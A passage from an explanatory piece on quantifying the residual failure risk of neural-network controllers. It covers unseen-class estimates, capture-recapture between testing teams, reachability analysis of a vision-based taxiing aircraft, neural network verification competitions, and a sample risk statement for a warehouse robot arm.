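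The same count also gives an estimate of how often the unseen classes cause failures. If the 40 failures came from 40,000 runs, the unseen classes together cause about 12 failures per 40,000 runs, or 3 per 10,000. Roughly this failure rate would remain if engineers perfectly repaired every class they had seen. The estimate would have distinguished the two controllers that each had about 105 repairs after 100,000 hours but very different remaining failure rates. If their teams had left the faults in place and counted repeats, the controller with many rare classes would have shown about 90 classes with a single failure, while the controller with only common classes would almost certainly have shown none.

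The estimate does not give the number of unseen classes, since a rate of 3 per 10,000 could come from one class or from a thousand. Any of them could be much more harmful than the failures already seen.

The estimate also assumes that each kind of failure appears as often in testing as it would in operation. An automated search makes some failures far more common, so unless testers reweight the results, as in importance sampling, the 30 per cent figure would apply to the next failure the search finds, not to the next accident in the warehouse. Reviewers can also distort the estimate by counting a dropped red parcel and a dropped blue one as separate classes when one repair would fix both.

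### How many classes did both teams miss?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and checking how many fish in a second catch carry marks. *Capture-recapture* works for failure classes as well. If one team finds 20 classes, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the team with 15 found half of the other team's classes. Assuming that it found half of *all* classes, the total is

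$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The two lists contain 25 different classes out of an estimated total of 30, which leaves about 5 unseen. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists. With 7 classes in common the estimated total would be 43, and with 13 it would be 23. An audit with planted flaws uses the same arithmetic, with the planted flaws as one of the lists.

The assumption fails if both teams tend to miss the same things. For example, a controller might have 60 failure classes, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard. If each team has a 70 per cent chance of finding each easy class and a 5 per cent chance of finding each hard one, then on average each team finds 16 classes, and the two have about 10 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 26 classes, less than half of the true number. The teams, having found about 22 between them, would think they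 had only about four left to find.

Some failures cannot appear on either list, such as a slip on a wet belt that the simulator can't reproduce, so the calculation leaves them out. Two teams that share a simulator, a failure criterion and a professional background will usually miss many of the same failures, so if the estimate is 30 classes, the true number is probably at least 30.

It helps to choose teams that work differently, such as a search program and a group of warehouse staff. But if the teams divide the work, with one testing heavy parcels and the other light ones, they will find few classes in common and the estimate will be too high.

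### What a repair does to the estimates

These calculations assume that the controller stays the same while its failures are being counted. If engineers repair all 20 classes on the first list before the second team starts, the two lists will have nothing in common and the capture-recapture formula will divide by zero. If they repair every class as soon as it appears, each class will contain one failure and the Good-Turing estimate will be 100 per cent. This estimate is correct, since only new classes are left, but it does not show how often they will occur.

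An update also weakens the evidence from earlier clean runs. If 2,700 clean runs come from the old version and 300 from the new one, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 1 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that all 3,000 runs would give. Engineers can count the older runs only if they have good reason to think that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which they seldom have for a retrained network.

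A sensible compromise is to repair the deployed controller immediately but keep running a frozen copy of the old version in simulation, where repeated failures harm nobody. The counts describe only the old version, but they still show how many rare classes of failure the training method tends to leave in a controller.

### Which starting points lead to failure

Engineers use *reachability analysis* to try to cover every starting state instead of a sample. They define the unsafe states and calculate all the states from which the controller will eventually enter one, a set called the *backward reachable tube*. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the car can only brake, every state at that speed less than 25 metres from an obstacle straight ahead is in the tube. A policy that brakes half a second late extends the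 tube to 35 metres.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) does this for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network uses the image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula converts these estimates into steering. The aircraft counts as unsafe once it is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

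Three numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. The calculation had three steps:

1. The researchers chose 101 values of each number, which gives about a million states.
2. For each state, the simulator produced the camera image and the controller chose its steering.
3. A program worked backwards from the runway's edge, adding each state from which the chosen steering leads into the tube.

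Because the last step reuses earlier results, each state needs one image instead of a whole simulated run. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. The researchers estimated that simulating a run from every state would take 67.5 days.

The tube was unexpectedly large at one point on the runway, where the network treated a marking at the side as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error, but the aircraft left the runway from other positions because the network couldn't detect the centreline properly.

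Chakraborty and Bansal describe the marking failure as hard to find by random simulation, which needed 145 runs on average to produce it once. But at about six seconds per run, that takes only about 15 minutes. The stronger argument for their method is that it shows the whole region from which the aircraft fails, so engineers can compare the regions for morning and night or see that the wing camera works better on one side of the centreline.

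The result is an approximation, not a proof. The states were 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, so the analysis could miss a failure that occurs only between them. The analysis also covers only one simulated runway at two times of day. A proof would need a mathematical description of what the camera sees from every position, which nobody has.

Using a grid quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. For an indoor robot with five state variables, the researchers used 24 million states and needed 6.5 days. A grid for a robot with ten variables and 21 values of each would have 17 trillion states, and producing the images at the same speed would take more than 11,000 years. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest replacing the grid with methods that scale better.

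### What a proof about a neural network covers

A *neural network verifier* tries to prove that every input in a stated set produces an acceptable output. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones. Researchers trained small networks to replace its large table of numbers. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its direction. An engineer might want to prove that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Testing 100 values of each input would take 10 billion calculations and still leave the values in between untested.

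A toy network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 shows how a verifier closes the gaps:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5)$$

Let $y$ be the score for "no turn needed", which must never exceed 0.8. The first term is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so these ranges give an upper bound of 1 for $y$. This bound is too loose to prove that $y$ stays within the limit, because it combines the largest first term with the smallest second term, and no single $x$ produces both.

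The verifier therefore splits the range into three pieces. The bound is 0.5 for $x$ up to 0.5, and 0.75 both from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. These pieces cover every possible input, including those nobody would have thought to test, so the verifier has proved the property.

Larger networks need many more pieces. Each neuron of this type is either off or on, so 300 of them have about $10^{90}$ combinations. A good verifier can rule out most of these without checking each one.

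*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the state of these tools. Seven competed on sets of problems that included ACAS Xu and image classifiers, among them VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. The time limits for the problems in each set could total at most six hours, which is an average of 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100. The tools ran on computers with at most one graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quick bounds with splitting, much as in the toy example.

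It may be possible to prove only a little about a large network on this list. A typical problem for an image classifier is to determine whether its answer stays the same when every pixel of one picture changes slightly. Each new picture needs its own proof. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Many robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions have billions of weights. NNV, one of the competing tools, has a method that works better on large networks, but it gives only a probability that the property holds.

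The competition's problems are also *open-loop*: they concern a single decision. A proof that the ACAS Xu network always advises a turn doesn't show that the turn will prevent a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move. Some tools, including CORA, can analyse the closed loop by adding a mathematical model of the plant. The proof then applies only to that model, and no longer holds if the real aircraft turns more slowly than the modelled one. According to Chakraborty and Bansal, closed-loop proofs work for controllers with a few numerical inputs but don't scale to those that use camera images. One reason is that most arrangements of pixels aren't pictures of anything, and nobody can define exactly which ones are.

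Verifiers can also be wrong. A tool in the competition earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found such an input. Rounding can also cause errors, because a result that holds in exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded numbers a computer uses. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding.

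### A statement of residual risk

An honest statement for the owner of the warehouse arm would give each result with its conditions. The figures here are illustrative.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and conditions | Version 12, dry parcels up to 5 kg, indoor light |
| What counted as a failure | A dropped or crushed parcel, contact with a person, or anything a warehouse worker would object to |
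| Recognition | Reviewers spotted 80 of 100 staged failures |
| Failure rate | Reviewers saw no failures in 6,000 randomly chosen runs, so the rate is probably below 0.06 per cent, allowing for those they miss |
| Unseen classes | The arm failed 40 times in 40,000 simulated runs, and 12 classes appeared once, so unseen classes cause about 3 failures per 10,000 simulated runs |
| Proof | For every input in a listed range, the network commands a grip of at most 20 newtons; this covers single decisions, not whole runs |
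| Not covered | Wet parcels, gloved hands, and any harm the reviewers would not recognise |
| Expiry | Any retraining, new gripper or new type of parcel |

The auditors should not combine these entries into a single probability of harm, because they have no figure for the items that are not covered, and leaving those out would count their risk as zero. The owner can still act on the uncovered items, for instance by keeping wet parcels away from the arm until someone has tested it with them.

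The owner can also check the statement against experience. If the simulator is realistic, the next 10,000 runs in the warehouse should produce about three failures from classes that never appeared in simulation. If they produce 15, the simulator is missing something or the auditors' estimate was wrong, and the other figures based on the same simulator need checking.
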